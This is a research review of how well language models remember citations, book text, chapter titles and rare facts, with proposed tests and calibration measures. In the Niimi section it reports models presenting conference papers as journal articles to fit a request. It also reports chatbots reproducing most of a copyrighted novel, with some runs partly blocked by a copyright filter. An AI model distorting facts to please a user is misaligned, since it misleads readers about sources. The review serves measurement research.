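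Picazo-Sanchez and Ortiz-Martin (2026) built the largest of these collections outside the open-model study, generating 74,196 references with nine models for *Evaluating the Integrity of LLM-Generated Citations*. They focus on whether false details contradict a source or have no source at all, rather than on which part of a reference is wrong most often. They also examined 127,063 references in papers published in 2023 and confirmed eight as invented, so rates from chatbot tests can't be used to estimate how many false references were published that year.

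### Newer models and the effect of reasoning

Nobody seems to have published results for each field of a reference from a model released in 2026 and tested without search. Studies of newer chatbots often leave web search on. Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) left it on in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, where they found that years were the most accurate field.

*Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (Niimi, 2026) provides the most recent closed-book evidence on whole references. Niimi asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, both released in late 2025, for ten famous journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics. Each model did this twice, once with extended reasoning and once with little or none, and had to fill in every field.

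| Model | Reasoning | Completely correct | Real paper with errors | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | none | 56% | 36% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | medium | 66% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | minimal | 63% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | high | 49% | 39% | 12% |

These models did far better than GPT-4.1, which got 15% completely right. They probably know more, but asking for famous papers instead of recent ones also made the task easier, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

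Many of the best-known papers on these topics appeared at conferences, which made it difficult to list only journal articles. With little or no reasoning, the models often gave conference papers or preprints instead. Many of these references had accurate details, and Niimi counted those as correct. With more reasoning, the models kept to journal articles more often, but sometimes only by presenting a conference paper as a journal article. The share of references with this error rose from 2.8% to 9.2% for GPT-5.2 and from 4.4% to 10.0% for Gemini.

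One of these was *Autoformer*, a NeurIPS 2021 paper on forecasting. The reference had the right title, authors and year, but named an IEEE journal and gave pages 1–15 instead of 22419–22430. Niimi argues that the model knew the real venue and changed it to meet the request. That is likely for such a well-known paper, but the printed example doesn't prove it. A tester could check by asking the same model for the paper without the restriction. If the correct venue and pages then appear, the original error came from the prompt, not a gap in memory.

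## What models retain of a book's chapters and wording

A tester can ask about a book at many levels of detail, from its plot to the wording of one sentence, whereas a reference has only a few fields. The table uses *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* to show how these questions range from testing gist memory to testing verbatim memory.

| What the model must supply | Example | How it could succeed without remembering the book |
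|---|---|---|
| Plot or argument | Alice follows a rabbit underground and ends up at a trial | from reviews, study guides or films |
| Names | the name missing from a sentence | by knowing the characters and guessing |
| Chapter titles in order | "Pig and Pepper", then "A Mad Tea-Party" | by guessing from the plot |
| Exact sentences | the next 50 tokens of a passage | from other texts that quote it |

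A tester placing a model on this scale should ask all four kinds of question about the same book, because models remember some books far better than others.

### Plot summaries from memory

In *Evaluating book summaries from internal knowledge in Large Language Models*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) had six models summarise well-known books without the text. The six models then rated every summary out of 10 against a human-written one from SparkNotes, a study-guide website. Most books averaged between 6 and 7, where a 6 means the summary includes most major plot points but misses key details or characters. The best average was 7.46, for *Pride and Prejudice*. Several of the models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so today's leading models would probably do better.

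Coronado-Blázquez points out that the training text about a famous book includes summaries of it, so a model can summarize the book well without drawing on the book itself. That text may well include the SparkNotes page, in which case a model that had learned the study guide could outscore one that had learned the novel. Minor scenes that the study guides leave out would make a better test.

*Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries written from memory with summaries the same model wrote with the full text in its prompt. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote five summaries of each kind for each of 25 classics, and both models judged every pairing. The summaries from the full text did better on average, but for a few books the summaries from memory did better, including Gemini's summaries of *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy*.

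Those exceptions are weak evidence of good memory. Some of the summaries Gemini wrote from the full text of *The Divine Comedy* were incomplete, so its summaries from memory were compared against a low standard. The judges also saw only the two summaries and had to pick the more complete one, so they could have counted an invented episode as extra information. Both studies tested only memory of plots, so they don't show how well models remember the argument of a nonfiction book.

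### Names

*OWL* (Srivastava, Korukluoglu et al., 2025) tested models on short passages from 20 novels. GPT-4o named the title and author for 92.3% of the English passages. When a passage had a character's name hidden, GPT-4o supplied the right name only 38.6% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B scored 76% on titles and authors and 22.8% on hidden names.

Srivastava and colleagues attribute the gap to the format, since chatbots are better at answering questions than at filling in blanks. But the two tasks also gave different clues. In the first task, the passage still contained the character's name, and a passage that mentions Alice is easy to identify. When the researchers hid the names there too, average accuracy across models fell by nearly half, from 63.8% to 33.6%.

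A model can also guess a missing name without having memorised the sentence. If it can identify the book and name its five main characters, a guess among them will be right about one time in five. Some of the wrong answers were other characters from the same book, as you'd expect if the models were guessing. The models scored close to zero on books from 2024, but that is too low a baseline for older books, because the models couldn't name the characters in the new ones. A fairer baseline would be the score from always answering with the name that is missing most often in that book's passages.

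### Exact sentences

In a test of verbatim extraction, the tester gives a model the beginning of a passage, called the prefix, and checks whether it continues exactly as the book does. The usual passage is 100 tokens long, with 50 in the prefix and 50 to reproduce. The simplest version checks one answer. A more informative version calculates the probability of the exact continuation,

*p* = Pr(*z*₅₁ | *z*₁…*z*₅₀) × Pr(*z*₅₂ | *z*₁…*z*₅₁) × … × Pr(*z*₁₀₀ | *z*₁…*z*₉₉)

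where *z*₁ to *z*₁₀₀ are the tokens of the passage. This product shrinks quickly. Even if the model gives every correct token a probability of 90%, *p* is only about 0.5%.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* applies this test to 200 books and 14 models. The researchers picked half of the books at random from Books3 and chose the rest, including popular titles and works by authors who sued Meta. They moved through each book ten characters at a time and counted a continuation as extracted if *p* was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. Fluent guessing gives far lower probabilities. In a novel from 2025, which the models could not have seen, no continuation reached a trillionth of the threshold, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations.

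For most of the 200 books, less than 2% of the text was extractable, even from Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorized the most. A few books had much more extractable text. The table compares the first Harry Potter novel with *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by one of the authors who sued. It gives the share of each book covered by continuations that the model had at least a 1%, 10% or 50% chance of generating.

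| Book | Model | 1% chance | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Harry Potter | Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Harry Potter | Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Sandman Slim | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Sandman Slim | Llama 1 65B | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Sandman Slim | Pythia 12B | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

All three models had trained on both books, so training on a book is not enough for a model to memorize it. An average over many books would hide exceptions such as George Orwell's *1984*. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized practically all of that novel, but about 0.6% of random passages from Books3.

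Models also memorize some parts of a book better than others. The seven largest models, from several companies, had all memorized the same two passages in Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain famous lines that many websites quote. A model can even reproduce exact sentences from a book it was not trained on. Microsoft's Phi 4 did not train on whole copyrighted books, but it could continue a few passages in Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* because Coates quotes the Bible and a speech by Barack Obama there. Testers should therefore sample passages from throughout a book and search the web for each one to see whether it appears in other texts.

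A model can remember text that a test fails to extract. About 12.5% of *Beloved* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prefixes, and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. Longer prefixes made no difference for the 2025 novel, so they did not simply make the text easier to guess. The standard test had therefore missed most of what the model remembered. Even the longest prefixes left gaps in some books, including one of about 45,000 characters in *We Were Eight Years in Power*, though still longer prefixes might have filled part of them.

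### Popularity and small differences in wording

In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) tested whether models remember popular books better. They gave a further-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B passages of 500 tokens from 32 Project Gutenberg books and compared the next 30 tokens it produced with the original text. The similarity correlated at 0.5 with the book's number of Goodreads ratings. With so few books, the 95% interval runs from about 0.18 to 0.72, so popularity seems to matter, but it is unclear how much.

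Part of the correlation may come from obscure books that were never in the training data. Ratings are also an imperfect measure of how many copies of a text exist, because they count readers. *The First Book of Adam and Eve* had only 344 ratings, yet it was one of the five books out of nine for which the ordinary Llama 3.1 70B scored above 0.4 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Religious websites may have copied it often.

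A test that requires an exact match misses a continuation with a single wrong comma. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds up the probabilities of all continuations that differ from the original by at most a few tokens. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 14% chance of giving the exact continuation and a 36% chance of giving either that or one of two near copies. For Wikipedia text and the open model OLMo 2 32B, this method raised the share of passages found to be extractable from 1.42% to 2.57%.

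Cooper and colleagues allow five changed tokens out of 50 in one example. Most passages differ by less than that between two editions of a novel, so this tolerance would make it hard to test which edition a model reproduces.

### Reproducing a whole book

Near-verbatim recall is the share of a book that a model reproduces in long, almost exact stretches. To measure it, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave chatbots the opening words of a book, asked them to continue, and compared the result with the original. Their program joins matching runs of words across gaps of up to ten words and keeps only blocks with at least 100 matching words. Recall is the number of words in these blocks divided by the length of the book.

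Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the opening request unaltered. Gemini reproduced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book and Grok 70.3%. Gemini's longest reproduced block was 9,070 words. These figures come from the best single runs, and some of Gemini's early runs triggered a copyright filter partway through, so ordinary users are unlikely to get the same results.

Most runs on other books recovered 10% or less, although Ahmed and colleagues had mainly picked books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized well. Grok reproduced 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, or about 3,700 words. Even for *Frankenstein*, which is out of copyright, the longest reproduced block was 448 words for Gemini and 275 for Grok.

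A low score can have other causes. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter of Harry Potter, so its recall of 4.0% doesn't show how much of the book it remembers. The measure also ignores passages that are out of order or shorter than 100 words.

Ahmed and colleagues noticed that, for every model and book, the text that failed to match the original often kept its plot elements, themes and character names. GPT-4.1 scored zero on *A Game of Thrones*, but in its version a pale shape still moves through the trees, and Ser Waymar still draws his sword against the Others and falls. Where George R. R. Martin wrote "A shadow emerged from the dark of the wood", GPT-4.1 wrote "A shadow emerged from the trees".

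This looks like gist memory without verbatim memory, but it gets the same near-verbatim recall score as nonsense. Ahmed and colleagues only looked at such text informally, and they warn against drawing strong conclusions from their examples. A tester could measure gist memory by listing the events and names in each chapter and counting how many appear in the model's version. The count would need the same caution as a summary, because the model may have learned these scenes from fan websites that retell them.

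### Learning facts without the wording

If models can know a story without knowing its sentences, they should be able to learn facts before they memorize the text that contains them. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with invented events, which a model could not have read about elsewhere. GPT-4o wrote a fact sheet for each event, then turned it into news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries and other documents. The researchers mixed these documents into ordinary web text, trained several models on the mixture and asked multiple-choice questions about the events. They left out questions that GPT-4o could answer without the documents.

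The models' answers improved well before the strongest ones could reproduce all the documents word for word. Models trained on the fact sheets alone memorized most of the sheets, but their answers improved least. Memorizing the exact wording of a fact was evidently not enough for a model to use it in answering a question.

The first result is less clear than it seems because the models also improved, though slightly less, on questions about events they had not trained on. Some of the gain must have come from learning what GPT-4o's invented stories are usually like. Only the difference in improvement between the two groups of questions can count as memory of particular facts. The experiment by Zucchet and colleagues, in which a model completed newly worded sentences about invented people, is better evidence that a model can state a fact without repeating the sentence in which it learned that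 fact.

Plots are easier for models to remember than sentences, perhaps because plots are told in more varied ways. Many texts tell the story of *Alice* in different words, but most of the book's sentences appear only in copies of it, always in the same form.

### Why chapter titles fall in between

Like a sentence, a chapter title has an exact wording, but it also tends to describe what happens, so a person who remembers only the story can often come close. They might call the seventh chapter of *Alice* "The Mad Hatter's Tea Party" instead of Lewis Carroll's "A Mad Tea-Party". Titles also appear in more places than most sentences, including the contents list, the chapter heading and study guides. E-book collections usually keep the headings, so failing to recall a title is better evidence of a gap in memory than failing to recall a page number.

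There seems to be no published test of whether models can recall chapter titles or contents lists. Extraction studies are not designed to test this, because they look for passages of 50 tokens or 100 words, which are much longer than a title. Ma and colleagues also removed the contents lists from the books they used before testing.

One experiment in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* comes close to testing recall of chapter titles. Given the first few words of the first Harry Potter book, Llama 3.1 70B generated nearly the whole novel, with a similarity of 0.992 to the original. It tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so the researchers supplied the next chapter's number but not its title. Any titles in the output therefore came from the model. However, the researchers didn't score the titles separately, and the 17 titles contain only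 about 60 of the book's roughly 80,000 words, so the similarity could have been just as high if every title was wrong.

*TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) provides indirect evidence about whether models know the order of events. It had models play characters from four famous series at a particular moment, such as Harry Potter in his first year at school. The characters were not supposed to know about later events, but GPT-4o got this right only 46% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 94.5% when it first had to identify the book and chapter of the event and decide whether the event lay in the character's future. Its accuracy on past events that the character had witnessed fell only from 90% to 83%, so it was not simply treating every event as a future one.

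GPT-4o must therefore have known roughly when most of these events happen. But Ahn and colleagues don't report how often it named the right chapter, and for many questions knowing the right book would have been enough.

### A test of chapter titles

To test recall of chapter titles directly, the tester should name the edition, give the model the first half of the contents list in its usual form, and ask for the remaining titles with their numbers. In a separate conversation, the tester gives the second half and asks for the first. The book needs titles that are hard to guess, which rules out novels like *The Great Gatsby* that only number their chapters.

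*Alice* has twelve chapters. Suppose a model sees the first six titles and gives these answers for the others:

| Chapter | Correct title | Model's answer | Wording | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | A Mad Tea-Party | The Mad Hatter's Tea Party | gist only | right |
| 8 | The Queen's Croquet-Ground | The Queen's Croquet-Ground | exact | right |
| 9 | The Mock Turtle's Story | The Lobster Quadrille | exact | wrong |
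| 10 | The Lobster Quadrille | The Mock Turtle's Story | exact | wrong |
| 11 | Who Stole the Tarts? | The Trial | gist only | right |
| 12 | Alice's Evidence | Alice's Evidence | exact | right |

The model gives the exact wording of four of the six titles and puts four in the right place, but not the same four, so a single score would hide the difference between errors of wording and errors of position. Counting pairs of titles in the right order is a better measure of order than counting titles in the right place. If a model leaves out one title, every later title moves up a place and looks wrong, although the order is still right. The six answers here form 15 pairs, and 14 are in the right order. A random order would get about half of the pairs right.

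Knowing the plot can raise both scores. Anyone who has seen a film of *Alice* knows that the trial comes near the end, and the titles in the prompt show what Carroll's titles sound like. For a baseline, the tester can give people who don't know the book a plot summary and the same half of the contents list, and ask them to write the missing titles. The tester can then give them the real titles in shuffled order to arrange. The order score will be more informative for a collection of essays, which has no plot.

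The sample size is the number of books, not chapter titles, because a model that has memorized a contents list as a single string will get every title in it right. Llama models can reproduce much of *Alice*, so it is a good check that the test works but a poor guide to how models do on ordinary books.

A model might also recite the list without connecting the titles to the story, like the models that memorized fact sheets but could not use them. The tester can check this by asking in which chapter the Cheshire Cat first appears, since the title of that chapter, "Pig and Pepper", doesn't mention a cat.

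## Telling a missing fact from one the model cannot retrieve

GPT-4.1 gave the wrong pages for the paper by Lewis and colleagues, but that error alone doesn't show whether the model never stored the page range or stored it and failed to produce it. A different question might recover the range, but only if the model stored it. The first large studies of rare facts could not separate these cases because they only scored answers to open questions.

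### Early evidence on rare facts

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted, for each trivia question, the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The open model BLOOM-176B answered 25% of questions correctly when about ten documents mentioned both, and over 55% when about 10,000 did. To check that the documents were the cause, the researchers trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell significantly on the questions for which they had removed many documents.

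When a subject and its answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents that mentioned only the subject, or only the answer, did not predict accuracy. Citation counts are a similarly weak measure of how often a page range appeared.

Mallen and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, measured each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 least popular of their 14,000 questions, a model with 6 billion parameters got 15% right and the much larger GPT-3 got 19%. Size helped mainly with popular subjects. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts.

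A model that had stored a fact but couldn't produce it would have got the same score as one that had never stored it. So these results don't on their own show that models had no room to store rare facts, though researchers usually took them to mean that.

### Testing storage and recall separately

Calderon and colleagues built a test called WikiProfile to distinguish facts a model is missing from facts it cannot retrieve. The test has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Thirteen models answered every question eight times, both with and without reasoning (working through intermediate text before answering).

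One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped to form the Scottish band Love and Money. The ten questions measure three things:

- **Encoding** means that the model has stored the fact. One question gives the Wikipedia text up to the word "bassist" and lets the model continue. The other gives the same text but ends with a question about the bassist's name. The model passes if it gets either one right in more than half of its scorable answers, without reasoning.
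- **Recall** means producing a stored fact in answer to a question that doesn't contain it. Two direct questions ask who the bassist was, and two reverse questions ask which band Paterson helped to form. The model has to pass all four.
- **Recognition** means picking the right answer from a list. The remaining four questions repeat the recall questions with four options each.

Each fact falls into one of five states, depending on its encoding and recall results. The table shows the share of facts in each state for five of the models.

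| State of the fact | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded, recalled without reasoning | 72.2% | 61.6% | 65.7% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Encoded, recalled only with reasoning | 14.9% | 21.5% | 10.3% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Encoded, not recalled | 10.9% | 12.2% | 19.6% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Not encoded, but answered with reasoning | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
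| Not encoded, not answered | 1.6% | 4.0% | 4.1% | 23.1% | 85.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro couldn't recall 26% of all the facts and GPT-5 couldn't recall 34%. With reasoning, these figures fell to 11–12%. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, had not stored most of the facts.

Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the pass marks, since a model needs one success out of two for encoding but four out of four for recall. Suppose a model passes each question for 90% of the facts, independently of the other questions. It would count as encoding 99% of the facts but recalling only 66%, even though all the questions were equally hard. Real results for the same fact are not independent, so the true effect is smaller, but it isn't negligible. GPT-5 passed all four questions for about 65% of the facts it had encoded, and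 both direct questions for 82.9%. Leaving out the reverse questions therefore halves its recall failures, from about 35% of encoded facts to a still substantial 17%.

### Rare facts and reverse questions

For the leading models, a fact's rarity affects recall much more than encoding. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones without reasoning.

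The older interpretation may still have been right about the older models. Most of the models that Kandpal, Mallen and their colleagues tested were small by today's standards, and Gemma 3 4B, a small recent model, had a much larger gap in encoding between popular and rare facts.

Smith and colleagues propose a possible explanation for why a stored fact can be hard to recall. In their account, a network represents more facts than it has separate dimensions, so the facts overlap and interfere with each other. The model recalls a fact when the fact's signal, which grows with the number of times it appeared in training, is stronger than the interference. A rare fact can therefore be stored with a signal too weak to produce an answer. The interference is roughly proportional to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of dimensions available for facts, so halving it would take four times as many dimensions.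 Smith and colleagues use this account to motivate the curve they fitted, but their data don't rule out other explanations.

The direction of a question also affects recall. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. With four options to choose from, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and they were easier for nine. The models could evidently connect Paterson with the band in both directions, but they had trouble producing the answer when the question reversed the order used in the source text.

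This is likely to affect page numbers strongly. References nearly always give the title before the pages, so a model's training text rarely contains a page number followed by the title it belongs to.

### What reasoning recovers

Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that models trained to reason had failed to recall. It recovered only 5–15% of the facts they had not encoded, according to Calderon and colleagues' summary, though the paper also gives 5–20%. The researchers conclude that reasoning mainly helps models reach facts they have already stored. The comparison is weak for the best models, because Gemini 3 Pro had failed to encode only about 40 of the facts and reasoning recovered about six of them.

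Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) also found in *Thinking to Recall* that reasoning lets models answer simple factual questions they could otherwise hardly ever answer, even though the questions need no logical steps. Reasoning helps partly by bringing up related facts first, but if the model invents one of those facts, its final answer is more likely to be wrong. For example, first recalling "NeurIPS 2020, volume 33" may help a model find the right page of the Lewis paper, but first writing "TACL 2023, volume 11" makes an error more likely because the paper did not appear in that journal.

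More reasoning does not always help models recall arbitrary numbers. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked models for closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. GPT-5.4 averaged 45% correct across the three at both low and medium reasoning effort. Calderon and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning, so this result doesn't contradict theirs, but it suggests that testers shouldn't expect much from raising the effort setting. The wording of the prompt may matter more. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models with and without an instruction to think step by step, and found that they do not do their best reasoning about remembered facts by default.

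### Recognising a number and producing it

The published tests closest to ones on page numbers use share prices and game scores, since nobody can work these out from general knowledge. Davidson and colleagues also asked the models whether a stated value was right, once with the true value and once with a slightly wrong one. For NBA games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time, and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time.

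These percentages aren't directly comparable, because a model that accepts every statement would score 100% on the true ones. A simple correction is to subtract the share of wrong values the model accepts from the share of right values it accepts. For the 2013 games this gives 80 − 12 = 68%, still well above 50%.

The averages across all three kinds of number look different. GPT-5.4 accepted 82% of right values and 36% of wrong ones, so its corrected figure is 46%, almost the same as the 45% of values it could produce. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 82% and 17%, so its corrected figure is 65%, the same as its score for producing values. The correction is too simple, because it assumes that a model either knows a value or accepts right and wrong ones equally often. Still, it shows that much of the apparent advantage of recognition in these averages could come from a tendency to accept any value.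 With medium instead of low reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 accepted more right values and slightly more wrong ones.

The same study's training experiments give better evidence for a real difference. Davidson and colleagues taught eight open models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to judge statements about these facts before they could produce the answers, and at some stages they judged well above chance while producing almost no correct answers. When the researchers then trained them on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to judge the statements declined more slowly. Similarly, a model might still recognise a page range it learned early in training but no longer be able to state it.

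In another experiment, the researchers replaced the answer to a fact and continued training. The models switched to producing the new answer but still accepted the old one. By analogy, a model might agree that the Lewis paper starts on page 9459 and also on page 1, as it does in the preprint. Yes-or-no questions should therefore name the version of the paper.

### A procedure for page numbers

The same approach can be adapted to test bibliographic details, although nobody seems to have published such a test. For the start page of the Lewis paper, the test would work as follows.

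1. **Ask openly.** Ask on which page of NeurIPS volume 33 the paper starts, several times and without reasoning.
2. **Ask inside a reference list.** Give several real references with their pages, then the target reference up to the point where its pages begin. Davidson and colleagues cite the Lewis paper themselves, and their entry ends "33:9459–9474, 2020", so a prompt in that style would stop after "33:". Repeat this in two or three citation styles, because the model may have learned the range in only one.
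3. **Offer choices.** Give the right start page and the start pages of three other papers in the volume, and shuffle the order each time.
4. **Ask in reverse.** Ask which paper starts on page 9459 of volume 33.
5. **Repeat the open and reverse questions with reasoning**, and tell the model to think step by step. Save the reasoning if the company shows it.

The second step can reveal the answer if the tester picks the wrong context. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu et al., 2025) includes examples of completions that depend heavily on a pattern. In one, a list of American presidents breaks off in the middle of John Adams's term, and the model completes it and adds "Thomas Jefferson (1801-1809)". Each term starts in the year the previous one ended, so part of the answer is already in the list. A table of contents has the same problem, because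 a paper that follows one ending on page 9458 will probably start on page 9459. The other references in the prompt should therefore come from different volumes.

Multiple-choice questions reveal even more. If the wrong options are thousands of pages away, rough knowledge that the paper is near the middle of the volume is enough to pick the right one, so some of the options should be close together. The tester should also show the same four options with a different paper's title. If the model still picks 9459, it is picking that number for some reason unrelated to the Lewis paper.

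The reverse question needs a similar check, because the Lewis paper is famous and a model might name it for any page of volume 33. Asking about a few other pages would show whether it does.

Another test is to give the model the first token of the right answer and let it continue. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) did this with 16 open models in *On the Tip of the Tongue*. On English questions with answers of at least two tokens, it corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model, so the improvement did not come merely from having a first token supplied. The right token corrected about two thirds of the errors when it had been among the model's top five choices, but less than a third when it had ranked below the top thousand.

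For a page number, though, the first token may contain most of the answer. In a model that splits 9459 into 945 and 9, the cue "945" leaves only one digit, which a guesser would get right about one time in ten. GPT-4.1 had already produced 945 at the start of its wrong page range for the Lewis paper, but did not follow it with 9. Sok and colleagues also compared right cues with equally plausible wrong ones, and found that models continued the right ones more confidently. A tester who can read the model's probabilities could make the same comparison, using the opening digits of other papers' page numbers in the volume as the wrong cues.

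The tester should read the wrong answers before drawing conclusions from the pattern of results. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined questions that a model answered correctly before further training and wrongly after it. Most of the apparent recall failures were answers that were in the wrong format or too wordy, and only a minority clearly named the wrong thing. A model that gives the right page number inside a long explanation has recalled it, even if an automatic scorer marks the answer wrong.

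### Reading the results

The table lists the most informative patterns for one detail. "Either" means that the result doesn't change the interpretation much.

| Open question | In a reference list | Choices | Reverse | With reasoning | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | right | right | stored and easy to recall |
| right | right | right | wrong | either | stored, but recalled only from title to page |
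| wrong | right | right | wrong | right | stored, and reasoning makes it retrievable |
| wrong | right | right | wrong | wrong | stored, but hard to retrieve |
| wrong | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | a weak memory, a rough idea of the position or a lucky choice |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | worked out from other facts, or stored but missed by the second step |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | no sign that the model stored it |

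Some columns give stronger evidence than others. A right start page in the open question or the reference list is strong evidence, even for a single paper, that the model has stored it, so testers can follow Calderon and colleagues in counting one success among several contexts as enough. One success is not enough for a publication year, which is much easier to guess.

A right choice among four options is weak evidence of recognition for a single paper, but the total across a group of papers is useful. With 50 papers, guessing would give 12 or 13 right answers on average, and a tester would need about 19 to be reasonably sure that the model recognised some of the right answers.

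The last row doesn't prove that the fact is missing. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their encoding questions may fail to detect stored facts, and longer prefixes recovered far more of *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B than the standard test did. If a model fails in several citation styles and with long reference lists, the fact is probably missing, but a tester can only report that none of the prompts produced it.

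This row will probably be much more common for page numbers than for Wikipedia facts. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that models were likely to have stored, from a source that companies tend to favour in training. GPT-4.1 had encoded 95.6% of them, but that is weak evidence of how many page ranges it has stored. The lottery numbers in the study by Davidson and colleagues may be a better guide, because they appear in print briefly and then drop out of use. For results from the earliest years, the models could neither produce the numbers nor recognise them reliably, and they did not do both well for any year.

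The share of missing facts should also depend on how often a paper is cited. The page range of a heavily cited paper appears in thousands of reference lists, so some of the model's failures on such papers may well be failures of recall. For a paper with ten citations, the model may have seen the range only a few times or never. A tester could check this by running the procedure on papers at several citation levels and comparing how often the reference-list prompt succeeds where the open question fails. If the main problem for obscure papers is storage, both should fail together, but if it is recall, the reference-list prompt should still work where the open question fails.

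The full procedure needs many answers per paper. Calderon and colleagues put the cost of profiling one leading model on WikiProfile at about $500. To reduce this, they suggest leaving out the multiple-choice questions or taking fewer samples. For page numbers, the multiple-choice questions are the easiest part to drop. A tester could start with the open question and the reference list for every paper, and use the other steps only where both fail or disagree.

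## Testing whether confidence falls as detail rises

A model that can't produce a correct page range is still useful if it marks the range it gives as doubtful. For this to work, its confidence has to fall from the title to the page range about as steeply as its accuracy does. A test therefore needs to measure confidence for each field and compare it with the share of correct answers.

### Why each field needs its own calibration error

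The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compares each bin's average confidence with its share of correct answers. ECE is the average of these differences, with more weight for fuller bins:

ECE = Σᵢ (*n*ᵢ / *N*) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

where *n*ᵢ is the number of answers in bin *i* and *N* is the total number of answers.

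Suppose a model gives 100 titles and 100 page ranges and states 65% confidence in each answer. If 95 titles and 35 page ranges are correct, all 200 answers fall in the 65% confidence bin, and 130 of them, or 65%, are correct.

| Answers | Stated confidence | Correct | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titles | 65% | 95% | 30 points |
| Page ranges | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| Both together | 65% | 65% | 0 |

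The pooled result looks perfect, but a reader who relied on the model's stated confidence would trust the titles too little and the page ranges far too much. ECE also doesn't show the direction of an error, so the tester should record whether the model was too confident or not confident enough in each field.

Small samples produce calibration errors by chance. Even if answers given with 65% confidence are right 65% of the time in the long run, a bin of 50 such answers will show an average error of about 5 percentage points, and a bin of five about 17. It is better to use a few well-filled bins and the same number of answers for each field.

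Comparing a model's confidence at different levels of detail is another check that needs no answer key. If page 200 is in chapter 8, the model should be at least as confident that a passage is in chapter 8 as that it is on page 200. Confidence of 70% in the page but only 60% in the chapter is inconsistent, wherever the passage really is.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A model can have no calibration error in any field and still give the reader little help. If it states 95% confidence for every title and 35% for every page range in the example, both figures are accurate, but the reader can't tell which 35 page ranges to trust.

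The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) detects this problem. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. A value of 0.5 means confidence doesn't help separate correct answers from wrong ones, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

In this example, AUROC is 0.5 within each field but 0.83 for both fields together, because the model is more confident about titles and gets them right more often. The pooled value shows only that the model is less confident about page ranges, the harder field, and the average confidence in each field shows this more clearly. AUROC should be calculated within a field, and it needs a reasonable number of both right and wrong answers. For the titles, it would depend on only five errors.

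### How to read a model's confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model for a confidence percentage after each field of the reference, because a single percentage for the whole reference would hide differences between fields.

The model's ordinary wording is a poor substitute for measured confidence. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models, without being asked to hedge, hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so about three quarters of the errors were not hedged. Hedging separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.56.

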